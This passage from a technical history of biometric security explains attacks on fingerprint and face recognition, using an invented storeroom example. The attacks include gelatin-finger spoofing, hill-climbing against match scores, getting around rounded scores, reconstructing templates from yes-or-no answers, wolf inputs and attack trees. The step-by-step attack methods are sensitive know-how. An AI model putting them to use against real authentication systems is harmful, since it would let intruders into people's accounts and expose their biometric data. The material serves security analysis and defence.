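The matcher applies the same threshold to a stranger's finger and to a gelatin copy of the owner's. The stranger's finger scores low because its ridges are different, but the copy has the owner's ridges and scores nearly as high as the real finger. A matcher that is better at recognising those ridges also recognises them more reliably in gelatin.

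In the invented storeroom example, a threshold of 70 gave a FAR of zero. If someone made ten attempts with a copy of Marta's finger, each scoring five points below one of her own scores, four would succeed at that threshold. Rejecting all ten would require a threshold above 88, which would also reject Marta nine times out of ten. The Siemens mouse behaved much like this in practice. Its strictest security setting stopped neither the revived traces nor prints lifted from glasses and CDs.

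A vendor could truthfully advertise a false acceptance rate (FAR) of one in a million for a reader that admitted most gelatin copies. Buyers had little other information about a reader's security. According to the *c't* article, the Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt and Germany's information security agency had run tests that deliberately looked for loopholes, but the results were never published. The magazine blamed pressure from manufacturers. Matsumoto wanted vendors to publish such tests, and standards bodies later defined separate error rates for presentation attacks, which include the use of gelatin copies.

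### The first liveness checks

A liveness check tests whether the object on the sensor is a living part of a person who is present, while the matcher determines whose it is. Matsumoto and colleagues found such measures proposed only in patents, and vendors seldom disclosed whether their products contained any. Two of the eleven systems, both made by Sony, listed live-finger detection, but they accepted gelatin fingers as the other nine did.

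Researchers had by then begun to publish methods for detecting whether a finger was alive. Derakhshani (1999), in *Determination of vitality from a non-invasive biomedical measurement*, used a capacitive sensor to follow a pattern that changes over living skin. Software turned the images into one-dimensional signals and measured their fixed structure and how they changed over time. A neural network trained on examples then classified the finger as live or not. Abhyankar and Schuckers (2004), in *A wavelet-based approach to detecting liveness in fingerprint scanners*, looked for the pattern that perspiration produces. They used about 30 images of live fingers, 30 of fakes and 14 of cadaver fingers, half to develop the method and half to test it. The abstract reports perfect separation on the development half, which is only weak evidence of how the method would perform on new fingers. Even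 a perfect score on the 22 or so non-living images in the test half would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 13%.

Commercial checks used cruder signals. The Siemens software compared the position and angle of each print with the last one, since a living finger never lands in exactly the same place twice. Siemens intended this check to stop revived traces and replays, but it failed, and the company could not explain why. Cognitec's Live-Check setting looked for the movement of a three-dimensional head. It rejected every still photograph but accepted a short video of a registered user turning his head slightly.

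Live-Check also meant that registered users were seldom recognised straight away. Van der Putte and Keuning's side of the argument had predicted this. In Hoepman's summary, the physical properties that such checks rely on vary so much between people that a more reliable check would reject too many real fingers for the system to remain usable. Suppose, for example, that the moisture of living fingers averages 16%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that of gelatin averages 23%, with a standard deviation of 2. (The averages are Matsumoto's readings and the spreads are invented.) A check that rejects anything above 20% would stop about 93% of the gelatin fingers but also reject about 21% of the living ones. Raising the limit to 23% would cut the share of living fingers rejected to about 8% but let half the gelatin ones through.

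Liveness checks raise the FAR and FRR problem again, one step earlier in the chain. A liveness check is a second classifier, in Derakhshani's case a trained one, and an attacker can try to fool it as well. It can reject only fakes that differ from live fingers in the signal it measures. A conductivity check stops ordinary silicone but misses conductive silicone, while a colour check may do the opposite.

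A fallible liveness check is still useful. Suppose a matcher accepts 80% of good copies and a liveness check catches 90% of those. Then 8% of attempts succeed, and about 22% of attackers get in if they have three independent tries. An 8% success rate is much lower than 80% but far higher than a FAR of 0.1%. The check also turns away more honest users. If the system has an FRR of 3% and the check wrongly rejects 5% of living fingers, nearly 8% of genuine attempts will fail. Stephanie Schuckers makes the same point in SecureIDNews' *Spoofing biometrics*, saying that extra measures do reject fakes but that their drawbacks can include more false rejections.

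### Copying a person or searching for an input

Matsumoto called his work "adversarial analysis", and later histories of adversarial machine learning list it among the field's forerunners. His work resembles that field because presenting a fake finger is a form of evasion.

The way the attacker finds the input is different. Write $A_c$ for the set of all inputs that the system accepts as person $c$:

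$$A_c = \{x : s_c(x) \ge \tau\}$$

An attacker who copies Marta's fingerprint aims for the small part of $A_c$ that contains her own samples, and needs one of her samples to do so. An attacker who searches can use any member of $A_c$, even one that resembles no finger, such as the random vectors in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. This attacker needs no print, but needs a way to find out what the system accepts.

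Tightening $A_c$ around real samples, as Zhao and colleagues did by training on noise, removes inputs that an attacker could find by searching. It cannot stop a perfect copy, which a perfect matcher would have to accept. The same gelatin fingers could work on eleven systems because they copied real fingers, which all eleven were built to recognise, rather than exploiting a quirk of any one matcher. Matsumoto therefore had no need to understand the systems' software.

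The distinction between copying a finger and searching for an input that the system accepts is less clear when there is a liveness check. A copyist then has to find a material that passes the check, even if it is otherwise unlike skin. Researchers did this kind of search by hand when they moved from silicone to gelatin and conductive silicone, trying only a handful of materials. Matsumoto's classification of possible frauds also includes an artificial finger that corresponds to "nobody", whose pattern could come from a generator instead of a real finger. He reported no trials with one.

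Evading recognition is even closer to the machine-learning case. Adler considers it easier than impersonation because the features only need to change enough to cause an error in the software. Covering one eye can defeat a face detector that relies on finding two, and an attacker who knows the feature extractor can add details to a sample that make it calculate the wrong features. Neither method requires another person's trait. Such an attacker, like anyone searching for an input the system will accept, benefits from repeated attempts and some sign of whether the last change made a difference.

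## Searching against the matcher's score (2001–2010)

The matcher's score is the most useful feedback an attacker can get. A password check shows only whether a guess is right, so the attacker can't tell a near miss from a distant one. A biometric matcher measures closeness, so an attacker who sees the score can tell whether each guess is better than the last. Hill climbing exploits this by repeatedly altering an input and keeping the changes that raise the score. Adler credits Soutar and colleagues with first proposing the method, in 1999.

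### How the search works

Suppose, using invented scores, that an attacker can send sets of minutiae to the storeroom's matcher under Marta's name, an attack at point 4 of the IBM list. The matcher returns a score out of 100, and the decision threshold is 55. The attacker generates three random sets, which score 9, 14 and 11, and starts from the one that scored 14. On each later attempt, the attacker makes a small change to the best set so far.

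| Attempt | Change to the current set | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move one minutia to the next cell | 17 | Keep |
| 2 | Add a minutia | 16 | Undo |
| 3 | Replace one minutia with another | 22 | Keep |
| 4 | Delete a minutia | 25 | Keep |
| 5 | Turn one minutia to a new direction | 23 | Undo |

Five attempts have raised the score from 14 to 25. The attacker continues until the score reaches 55 and the system accepts the set as Marta's. The attacker never sees her finger or her template.

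A rough calculation shows how much the score helps an attacker. The IBM group's estimate of $2^{-80}$ for a blind guess assumed a grid of 400 cells with four possible directions in each, giving 1,600 possible minutiae. If an idealised matcher's score were the number of submitted minutiae that agree with the template, an attacker could submit the 1,600 possibilities one at a time and learn exactly which 40 are in Marta's template, whereas a blind guesser has to get 25 right in a single attempt. Real scores are harder to interpret, because matchers tolerate distortion and may penalise surplus minutiae. A search can also get stuck at a point where no small change raises the score, and the attacker then has to start again from a different point.

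### Rebuilding faces and fingerprints

Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, used the method on faces. Given only the identity of an enrolled person, his program could upload any picture to a face recognition server and get back its score against that person's template. The program first submitted photographs of unrelated people from its own collection and used the highest-scoring one as the starting image.

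The changes have to be plausible for the trait. The images were 150 by 200 pixels, which makes 30,000 pixels, and Adler reports that a search which alters random pixels gets nowhere. He used eigenfaces instead. These are patterns that a statistical analysis extracts from a collection of faces, and adding a little of one changes the whole face smoothly, as if blending in a trace of another person. If $x_k$ is the current image and $e_k$ the eigenface chosen for step $k$, the next image is

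$$x_{k+1} = x_k + c_k e_k$$

where $c_k$ is whichever of six small amounts gives the highest score. The search settled after about 2,500 steps, or some 15,000 comparisons.

In a typical run, the score rose from 0.72 (two very different people, on that software's scale) to 0.94 (a very probable match). The eyebrows, nose and mouth changed most. Hair, ears and the width of the face hardly changed, probably because the template holds no information about them. The paper shows representative runs but doesn't report how many succeeded or failed. Uludag (2006), in *Secure Biometric Systems*, summarises Adler's tests on three commercial face systems, in which about 4,000 steps gave nearly 99.9% confidence of a match.

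Encrypting the stored template does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never reads the template. Adler gives the example of an agency that is allowed to compare its own records with a database of wanted people. If the agency receives match scores, it can reconstruct pictures of the people in the database, which it was not meant to have.

Fingerprints needed a different kind of change, because a pattern that alters the whole image does not move individual minutiae in a useful way. In 2004, Umut Uludag and Anil Jain of Michigan State University published an attack that submits minutiae directly instead of an image. The attacker therefore has to know the template format, which someone who submits images does not need. They also assume that the attacker knows the size and resolution of the sensor's images, which manufacturers generally announce. For a sensor with 300 by 300 pixels,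 the ridges lie about 9 pixels apart, which gives a grid of 33 by 33 cells. The program makes 100 random sets of 25 minutiae, picks the best, and then cycles through four kinds of change: moving or turning a minutia, adding one, replacing one and deleting one.

In the attack on one account, the best of the 100 starting sets scored 5.6, and the score rose to 8.6 by the 150th step and 10.5 by the 175th. Uludag reports that the search breaks accounts in significantly fewer attempts than the 1,000 that random submissions need on average at a FAR of 0.1%. He also improved the guesses by using fingerprint patterns. Nearly all fingers have a left loop (33.8%), a right loop (31.7%) or a whorl (27.9%), and minutiae are denser in some parts of each pattern than in others, particularly below the centre. The improved program guesses a pattern, places minutiae where that pattern usually has them, and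 tries another pattern if 300 attempts fail.

### Rounding the score

Soutar also suggested reporting the score only in coarse steps as a defence. The specification of BioAPI, a standard interface through which applications call biometric software, recommended this in 2001. If the storeroom's matcher rounds down to the nearest ten, the attacker's starting score of 14 is reported as 10. The first improvement raises the score to 17, which is also reported as 10, so the attacker undoes it. The third attempt, which adds five points, now starts from 14 and reaches 19, which is again reported as 10, so small improvements look useless to the attacker.

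Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, found a way around quantized scores. Suppose the true score is 14 and the attacker sees 10. The attacker adds random noise to the image until the reported score drops to 0, then adjusts the amount so that the true score is just below 10, say 9.9. A change that adds three points now raises the true score to 12.9, and the reported score jumps from 0 to 10. The attacker keeps the change and removes the noise, which brings the true score to about 17. To stop the noise from interfering with the change, Adler divided the face into quarters, altered one and put the noise in the diagonally opposite one.

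Adler tested this on commercial face recognition software with five randomly selected target images and three step sizes for rounding the scores, the finest of which amounted to no rounding. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer of the time. He converted the scores into a confidence, the probability that two images with a given score show the same person. In a representative run, confidence rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with the finest steps, 0.997 with the middle ones and 0.978 with the coarsest. Every run ended above 0.95, even with the coarsest steps.

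The 2004 paper gives the coarsest step as a change of at most 10.6% in the confidence, and *Vulnerabilities of biometric encryption systems* also speaks of match confidence. Adler's later chapter on biometric system security describes the step as a 10% change in the FAR, which is probably a slip. Adler states that, at the coarsest step, the rebuilt image would not have got past a system set to a FAR of 1%, though he expected better versions of the search to do more. Rounding therefore slows the attack and, if coarse enough, weakens it, but Adler pointed out that steps this coarse also remove much of the information that legitimate users want from the score.

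A system can also leak a coarse score unintentionally. Biometric encryption ties a secret key to a person's trait, so that only a similar sample releases the key. Since two samples are never identical, such schemes use error-correcting codes, which repair a limited number of wrong bits. Adler (2004), in *Reconstruction of source images from quantized biometric match score data*, notes that the distance to the nearest valid code word can serve as a score. Adler later used such a score to rebuild a face image from one of these schemes.

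### When the answer is only yes or no

Adler concluded that a designer should either restrict what people can submit or return only a match or non-match decision. Uludag agreed that the decision alone doesn't show a searcher whether a change to a template has brought it closer to a match. The searcher can then only submit random templates, about 1,000 of them on average at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

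That estimate is still a rough guide for getting into an account, but it turned out to be too optimistic about privacy. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered face templates almost exactly from yes-or-no answers, which they claim is a first. They considered systems that use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare two templates without decrypting them, and that output only the decision. They assumed that the attacker can submit any list of numbers as a feature vector under the victim's name and can run the feature extractor on pictures of their choice.

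The attack is geometric. The feature extractors in the study turn a face into 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. The system accepts every point within some distance $T$ of Marta's template, so the accepted points fill a ball centred on the template.

To find the centre, the attacker first submits the features of other people's faces until the system accepts one. This takes about 100 attempts if the system wrongly matches 1% of strangers and 1,000 if it matches 0.1%. From the accepted point, the attacker moves a distance of $2T$ in a random direction, which is far enough to be outside the ball. The edge lies between these two points, so the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line that contains the edge, and repeats. Twenty tests locate the edge to within about a millionth of $T$. Repeating the search in different directions gives 513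 edge points, one more than the number of dimensions.

All the edge points are equally far from the template $f$. For any two of them, $q_i$ and $q_j$, subtracting one distance equation from the other removes both $T$ and the square of $f$, and leaves

$$2f \cdot (q_i - q_j) = \lVert q_i \rVert^2 - \lVert q_j \rVert^2$$

In two dimensions, three edge points are enough, for example (5, 7), (6, 6) and (−1, 7). The first and third give $12f_1 = 24$, so $f_1 = 2$. The first and second give $2(f_2 - f_1) = 2$, so $f_2 = 3$. The hidden template is (2, 3), and each of the three points is 5 away from it. With 512 dimensions there are 512 such equations, which a computer solves immediately. The attack takes $20 \times 513 = 10{,}260$ attempts plus those of the first stage, for a total of about 10,360 or 11,260.

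Rahimi and colleagues tested this on 300 people from a public photo collection, using two widely used feature extractors, ArcFace and FaceNet. The recovered templates differed from the real ones by less than 0.00007, while the decision thresholds were around 1. A simpler method, averaging the accepted strangers' vectors, left an error of at least 0.3 after the same number of attempts, because faces that resemble Marta's are not spread evenly around hers.

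They then used a face generator to find a realistic face whose features matched each recovered template, and submitted that face to a system where the victim was enrolled. The table shows the share of these faces accepted by systems that wrongly match 1% or 0.1% of strangers.

| Enrolled photograph and extractor in the new system | ArcFace, 1% | ArcFace, 0.1% | FaceNet, 1% | FaceNet, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
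| Same photograph, same extractor | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Different photograph, same extractor | 96.3% | 77.3% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Same photograph, different extractor | 85.3% | 69% | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| Different photograph, different extractor | 80% | 55% | 65% | 33.6% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 98% comes from the first row, the easiest case. The last row is closer to the situation of a thief using the picture against an unrelated service. Its success rate of a third to four-fifths is still serious, since a random stranger's photograph would succeed 0.1% or 1% of the time.

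An attacker who only wants to enter Marta's account can stop after the first stage, because the system has already accepted a vector. With the other 10,260 attempts, the attacker learns what she looks like to the software, which is useful against other systems and harms her privacy. Those attempts also make the attack easy to notice. A cap of 50 attempts a day on each account would stretch the attack to more than six months, but it would have to count successes as well as failures, because the system accepts many of the attempts.

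The attacker also needs a way to submit feature vectors that bypasses the camera and the extractor. The extractors in the study normally produce vectors of length 1, and most of the test points in the search have other lengths, so a length check would stop the attack as published. It might not stop a version that searches only vectors of length 1. The experiments cover only faces, and Rahimi and colleagues leave other traits and combinations of defences to later work.

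By the same geometry, hill climbing seems inefficient when the system releases scores, because each squared distance gives one of the equations directly. Rahimi and colleagues trace this approach to work by Mohanty and others in 2007. Solving the equations recovered the template almost perfectly after 513 attempts. Hill climbing still had an error of about 0.33 after 4,000 attempts, which is close enough to be accepted but much less exact.

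### From a stolen template back to an image

An attacker who has stolen the template can skip the search. Vendors used to say that a stolen template was useless, because nobody could turn it back into a fingerprint or a face. Adler lists their reasons: a template records features instead of the image, covers only a small part of the image, takes up a few hundred bytes, and uses a secret format. On this view, a stolen template was as harmless as a stolen password hash, the scrambled form in which computers store passwords.

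The claim was wrong for many face and iris systems of the time, whose features were weighted sums of pixel values. These systems computed a template $y$ from an image $x$ roughly as $y = Hx$, where $H$ is a matrix of weights. The pseudo-inverse $H^{\dagger}$ reverses this mapping as well as possible, so $H^{\dagger}y$ approximates the original image.

Fingerprints took more work because minutiae mark where ridges end or split but don't directly describe the ridges in between. In a 2001 bachelor's thesis at the Australian National University, C. J. Hill worked out how one vendor stored its templates and wrote software that drew line patterns to fit the minutiae. The software tried each possible direction and position for the main landmarks of the print and kept the image with the best match score. The images didn't look like fingerprints to a person, but the matcher accepted them.

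Ross, Shah and Jain (2005) reconstructed fingerprints from minutiae without using the matcher's score. They used small groups of neighbouring minutiae to infer the direction of ridge flow across the whole finger, used the flow to infer the class of the print, such as loop or whorl, and drew ridges to fit. Adler reports that they got the class right in 82% of cases. This figure measures how much a minutiae template reveals about the overall pattern, not the share of attacks that succeed. Uludag describes a method by Ross and colleagues that draws ridges along the inferred flow lines. In tests on part of a database of 2,000 fingerprints, a commercial system accepted about 23% of the reconstructed prints as the real ones.

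All of this requires a template that the thief can read. Ross, Shah and Jain (2007) explicitly assume that the template has already been decrypted. Encrypting stored templates therefore helps here, unlike against hill climbing, though ordinary systems have to decrypt a template to compare it.

Reconstruction later improved. In *FM Model Based Fingerprint Reconstruction from Minutiae Template*, Feng and Jain identify a shared weakness of the earlier methods, which draw many minutiae that the template did not contain. In their 2024 survey, *Reversing the Irreversible*, Gomez-Barrero and Galbally call it "an accepted fact" that a matching sample can be rebuilt from an unprotected template.

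### One input for many people

Hill climbing and reconstruction both target one person. A wolf attack looks for a single input that matches many people's templates, so the attacker can use it on an account without knowing anything about its owner. The guess with a minutia in all 400 cells, described earlier, is a wolf. Its chance of matching was about $2^{-21}$ at a threshold of 25, compared with the IBM group's figure of $2^{-80}$. At a threshold of 10 it is about 57%, because on average 10 of the template's 40 minutiae will have the guessed direction by luck.

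*Wolf Attack Probability* turns this into a general measure. Let $s$ be any input the system can receive, and average its chance of a match over everyone's templates $t$. The wolf attack probability is the average for the most successful input:

$$\text{WAP} = \max_{s}\; \underset{t}{\text{average}}\; \Pr[\,s \text{ matches } t\,]$$

The FAR averages over inputs as well as templates and uses only real people's samples as inputs, so it can never exceed the WAP and may be far below it. An attacker needs at least 1/WAP wolves to cover every template.

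The same work found a universal wolf, an input that matches every template at any threshold, in a published algorithm for recognising people by the veins in a finger. The algorithm reduces an infrared image to 80 by 60 pixels and labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous. It then counts the pixels where one image has vein and the other has background, and rejects the pair if this count is too high relative to the number of vein pixels. Ambiguous pixels never count as mismatches, so an input made up only of them has no mismatches with any template. The flaw is in the matching step. The study found no universal wolf for the complete system, in which a feature extractor would have to produce such an image from something on the sensor.

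A wolf attacker in this sense knows the matching algorithm completely, while the attacker studied by Zhao and colleagues submits random vectors and needs to know only their length and range of values. The random attacker's chance of success equals the share of the input space that the classifier accepts. For the face data, the user's own samples took up about $6 \times 10^{-98}$ of the space, so a classifier that accepted only the region around them would be safe from random guessing. Ordinary training does not produce such a classifier, because it penalizes mistakes only on the training examples. In parts of the space with no examples, the classifier can accept or reject inputs without penalty.

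Some users are also much more vulnerable than the average rates indicate. In one voice system, a user's classifier with an equal error rate of 3% had a 55% chance of accepting a random vector. Submitting random raw data to the feature extractor worked less well, but still succeeded 12% of the time against a system with an equal error rate of 5%. These findings concern classifiers trained for each user. If a system accepts only points close to a stored template, the accepted region is a tiny part of a high-dimensional space, so Rahimi and colleagues start with real faces instead of random numbers.

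### How these attacks resemble attacks on machine learning

In query-based evasion, an attacker who cannot look inside a model submits altered inputs and uses the outputs to find one that the model misclassifies. If the model returns scores, the procedure is close to Adler's, since the attacker changes the input, checks the score and keeps the changes that help. If it returns only a label, attackers often search for the boundary between two labels, as Rahimi and colleagues do with their midpoints. An evasion attacker typically starts from a given picture and must keep the change small enough that a person still sees the same thing, whereas a hill-climbing attacker can start from any face and change it without limit.

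Model inversion is closer in purpose to Adler's face search. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data, such as the face of someone whose photographs were in that data. Adler's search also produces a picture of a person the attacker has never seen, and researchers in adversarial machine learning later classed hill climbing as a privacy attack.

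The main difference is what the attacker extracts. Marta's template is a separate record, and the search recovers that record or an input equivalent to it. Training data leave no such record in a model, because training spreads the influence of many examples over all the parameters. Searches against a stored template neither recover nor change the parameters of the feature extractor, the trained part of a modern face system. An input found by climbing towards Marta's template normally won't work against a colleague's account, unless it happens to be a wolf. If the system can issue her a new template in a different form, the old one loses its value there without retraining.

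This difference disappears in the systems that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt, because enrolling a user trains a model, and an attacker who searches for an accepted input is attacking that model. They compare their setting with membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Such attacks usually rely on detailed confidence values, whereas a login system should give out only its decision. They note that if it did give out confidence values, an attacker could use them to move step by step towards an accepted input.

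None of this shows that one field learned the method from the other. Adler describes hill climbing as "simply one type of multi-dimensional optimization algorithm" and reports that other standard methods work as well or better. Anyone who can submit inputs and see a numeric score for each could come up with hill climbing without having read about biometrics.

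## Longer lists, attack trees and the stored template (2003–2011)

Hill climbing is hard to place on a diagram of numbered attack points, because the attacker sends data in at one point and reads the score at another. Bolle and colleagues left it outside their eleven points in 2002. Over the next few years, other researchers lengthened the list, sorted the attacks by cause instead of location, and tried attack trees, which can show an attack with several steps.

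### From places to concerns

Mansfield and Statham (2002) drafted *User and Application Security Issues for Biometric Systems* for BIOVISION, a European project on how organisations could introduce biometrics successfully. The draft lists 28 concerns, 17 about applications and 11 about users. For each application concern, they aimed to record the consequences, the traits affected, the equivalent problem with passwords and tokens, the available remedies, and whether these had solved it.

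Some of the users' concerns do not fit on the IBM diagram because they can arise even when the system works exactly as its owner intends. Users might ask whether anyone could search the enrolment database for criminal suspects, or whether a system that identifies people could help a stalker. They might also worry about "function creep", the gradual use of the data for more intrusive purposes.

Mansfield and Statham also separated problems that share a number on the IBM list. Someone using a gelatin finger and someone imitating Marta's voice both attack point 1, but a liveness check may catch the gelatin and cannot catch the mimic, who is alive. Bolle and colleagues at IBM ranked replay among the two most dangerous attacks, while Mansfield and Statham saw no obvious reason why it should be worse for biometrics than for other ways of logging in. A password is no harder to capture and resend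 than a biometric sample, but Marta can change her password afterwards, unlike her voice.

An inventory of concerns can list the same problem under several entries. A copied fingerprint, for example, belongs under spoofing, "biometrics are not secret" and theft of the user's trait. Mansfield and Statham acknowledged that their entries overlapped a good deal.

### Twenty points and ten steps

Nick Bartlow and Bojan Cukic instead enlarged the diagram in 2005. In *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, Roberts (2006) counts 20 attack points and 22 possible vulnerabilities in their framework. He credits them with adding three components: administrative supervision, the surrounding IT environment, and the token, such as a badge, that a user presents. Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2018) redrew the framework in *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System*. Five of the twenty points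 in their drawing mark things a dishonest administrator can do, from helping with a fake sample at the sensor to enrolling somebody falsely and overturning the final decision.

Roberts thought such diagrams were becoming less useful to practitioners as they grew. He proposed analysing separately who attacks, by what route, and which weakness lets them succeed. He counted authorised users among the possible culprits, including an administrator who misconfigures the system by mistake.

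Adler's chapter of 2007 goes through a biometric system in ten lettered steps. The last column of the table shows the nearest IBM point.

| Step | What can go wrong there | IBM point |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity claim | Someone enrols with false papers | None |
| B. Presentation | Someone fakes or disguises a trait | 1 |
| C. Sensor | An attacker bypasses the sensor or replays an image | 2 |
| D. Segmentation | The software fails to find the face or finger in the image | None |
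| E. Feature extraction | A prepared sample produces the wrong features | 3 |
| F. Quality control | Bad samples pass as good, or good ones as bad | None |
| G. Template creation | A thief rebuilds an image from the template | None |
| H. Data storage | An attacker copies or changes templates, in storage or on the way to the matcher | 6 and 7 |
| I. Matching | An attacker distorts the scores or the threshold | 5 |
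| J. Decision | Tired or bored operators stop checking properly | 8 |

The identity claim comes before any biometric processing. Adler points out that a passport may rest on a less secure "breeder document", such as a birth certificate from a local office. If Marta's supervisor accepts forged papers, the system will match the wrong person to the claimed identity for years. The IBM diagram had included segmentation and quality control within other modules. Adler notes that quality software often treats fine-grained noise as a sign of a poor image and lines as a sign of a good one, so an attacker who learns the rule can add features that make the software rate a sample as either good or poor.

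Steps E and I have IBM equivalents, but Adler describes different attacks there. At step E, Adler replaces the IBM list's Trojan horse with a prepared sample, which is much closer to evasion in machine learning. At the matcher, Adler considers systems that compute one threshold for everybody from the differences among enrolled people. An attacker can shift that threshold by enrolling specially made samples. This is essentially poisoning, though Adler gives it a single sentence and doesn't mention machine learning.

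### Sorting by cause

In 2008 Anil Jain, Karthik Nandakumar and Abhishek Nagar divided the vulnerabilities of biometric systems into intrinsic failures and adversary attacks. An intrinsic failure is a wrong decision caused by the limits of the sensor, features or matcher. In an adversary attack, someone exploits a weakness. These attacks fall into three groups: abuse of administrative powers, insecure infrastructure, and overtness, which means that people show their faces and leave their fingerprints in public.

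A designer can use these causes to choose a remedy. Suppose somebody has replaced Marta's template, which is an attack at point 6 on the IBM diagram whoever did it. If an outsider broke into the database, better access control or encryption would have helped. If the administrator did it, those measures may achieve nothing, and the organisation needs a rule that two people must approve each change.

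The boundary between intrinsic failure and attack is not always clear. An intruder can deliberately exploit an intrinsic failure by borrowing colleagues' badges until his own finger matches one of their templates. Joshi and colleagues call this a zero-effort attack, but they also use the term for the ordinary rejection of a rightful user, which involves no attacker.

### Do more points bring more insight?

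Joshi and colleagues' fingerprint model is a good test of whether lengthening the list was worthwhile. They count fifteen vulnerable points in their introduction but number sixteen in their table. Points 1 and 2 are the same input device, listed once for fakes and once for denial of service, an attack that stops rightful users from using the system. Points 14 and 15 are both the channel from the decision module to the application, listed once for false matches and once for false non-matches.

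Those errors arise in the matcher, and the table's remedy, a more robust matcher, would not protect a channel. The table has no entry for forging a message on that channel, such as the false "yes" to a lock that the IBM group had in mind at point 8, so adding two numbered points has made this part of the model less accurate.

Joshi and colleagues also add a numbered point for the module that protects templates cryptographically, and they consider side-channel attacks on it and on the matcher. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time or electrical power that a computation takes. They report that Javier Galbally and colleagues timed a NIST fingerprint matcher and found that higher scores took longer to compute on average. A system that hides its scores may therefore still leak rough versions of them through its computation time, which is what an attacker needs for hill climbing.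 In another experiment, researchers analysed the power consumption of a matching module and recovered part of a stored print, one minutia for each direction.

The matcher had been on the IBM list since 2001, as point 5. The IBM group had asked only what an attacker could change there, and the new finding came from asking what an attacker could read. None of the sixteen points covers the data used to train a recognition algorithm, although by 2018 researchers had been studying attacks on training data for more than a decade.

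### The cheapest chain of steps

An attack tree shows which steps an attacker must combine and which combination costs least, which even a long list of attack points doesn't. Schneier had proposed the diagram in *Attack Trees* (1999), and Cukic and Bartlow applied it to biometrics. The attacker's goal is at the top, with subgoals branching below it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while an AND node requires all of its branches. The analyst estimates a cost for each step at the bottom and works upwards, taking the cheapest branch at an OR node and the sum at an AND node.

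The table shows such a tree for the storeroom, with invented costs. Each row is one alternative under the top-level OR node, and the steps within a row are joined by an AND node. The row on templates contains another OR node.

| Way into the storeroom | Steps, all of them necessary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Marta's finger | Lift a print, $50; make the copy, $150; get past the liveness check, $1,500 | $1,700 |
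| Substituted template | Reach the database, by bribing an administrator, $2,000, or by breaking in over the network, $4,000; make a template in the right format, $300 | $2,300 |
| Search against the matcher's score | Reach the matcher's input, $1,800; read the scores, $700; run the search, $100 | $2,600 |
| Enrolment with false papers | Forge the papers, $800; convince the supervisor, $400 | $1,200 |

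The cheapest chain is false enrolment, at $1,200. If the owner bought a better liveness check that cost $3,000 to beat instead of $1,500, the copied finger would cost $3,200, but the storeroom would be no safer, because the cheapest way in would still cost $1,200. If the supervisor instead confirmed papers with the office that issued them, so that a successful forgery cost $3,000, false enrolment would cost $3,400 and the copied finger would become the cheapest attack, at $1,700. The better liveness check would only then be worth buying, because it would raise the minimum to $2,300, the cost of substituting a template.

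The example also shows that an attack tree depends on the list of attack points used to build it. The original eight points did not include enrolment, so an analyst who took the branches from them would have found a copied finger to be the cheapest attack and spent the money on the liveness check. Schneier advises giving a finished tree to someone else to look for missing branches, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

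Costs also vary with the attacker. A dishonest administrator who already has access to the database needs only to make a template, for $300, so the system whose attack tree looks safest against outsiders may offer little protection against staff. Schneier's examples of different attackers are students, who are unlikely to bribe anyone, and organised criminals, who can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison.

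In *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Olaf Henniger and two colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute built an attack tree from real steps. They scored each step for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Making a fake finger from a good image scored 8 (basic difficulty), lifting a usable print from a surface scored 14 (moderate), and getting past a liveness check scored 22 (high). At an AND node, where every step is required, they used the highest score instead of the sum. They therefore rated the whole attack as high difficulty with an effective liveness check and moderate without one.

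Using the rating of the hardest step makes sense for expertise, because an attacker who can beat the liveness check can presumably also make the fake. It makes less sense for time, since the hours spent on each step add up. Henniger and colleagues wanted further studies of their scores for lifting prints and beating liveness checks. They also assumed that nobody could read or alter the stored template, and advised evaluators of real systems to check this assumption.

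Marasco, Shehab, Rauf and Cukic (2017) note in *Attack Trees for System Protection against Evolving Biometric Presentation Attacks* that attack trees do not adequately represent why someone attacks, what they risk if caught, or how widely a weakness is known. They mention a woman who paid a surgeon to alter her fingerprints and then got through a border check. Surgery looks like a poor choice in a table of costs unless the analyst knows what she stood to lose if recognised. The paper supplements the tree with Security Cards, a set of 42 prompts about an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and about the harm to people.

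### Stealing and changing templates

The template database deserves its own analysis because attacks on it can have quite different results. Mansfield and Statham distinguish the confidentiality of a template from its integrity. Theft breaches confidentiality, while substitution, addition and deletion breach integrity. Even if a thief copies every template, the system can still make correct decisions, provided it can reject copies that someone feeds back to it.

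A thief who copies a stored template leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. The stolen template may work in another system that uses the same format, or allow the thief to rebuild an image of the trait, as the previous section described. The thief may also get other credentials along with it that work without a fingerprint. They can try to submit the template to the system it came from as if it were a new sample. Mansfield and Statham suggest marking stored templates before signing them, so that the matcher can refuse one that arrives from the sensor's side. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that reveals any alteration to the template, but keeping the template secret takes access control or encryption.

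Substitution lets the intruder in under Marta's name and locks her out, which she will notice the next time she tries to enter the storeroom. The effect on the log lasts longer. Mansfield and Statham warn that if a system is shown to be vulnerable to such tampering, a prosecution based on its records may fail, even if there is no sign that anyone tampered with it.

The effect of adding a template depends on how the system combines scores. Suppose the storeroom uses the averaging rule from the first section, with a threshold of 0.60, and an intruder adds his own template to Marta's three. His finger scores 0.82 against his template and 0.10 against each of hers, averaging 0.28, so the door stays shut. Marta's earlier sample averaged 0.61 and now averages 0.48, so she cannot get in either. If the system takes the best single score instead, the added template admits him and she notices nothing.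 An intruder can also add a template under a new name and become a user whom nobody enrolled.

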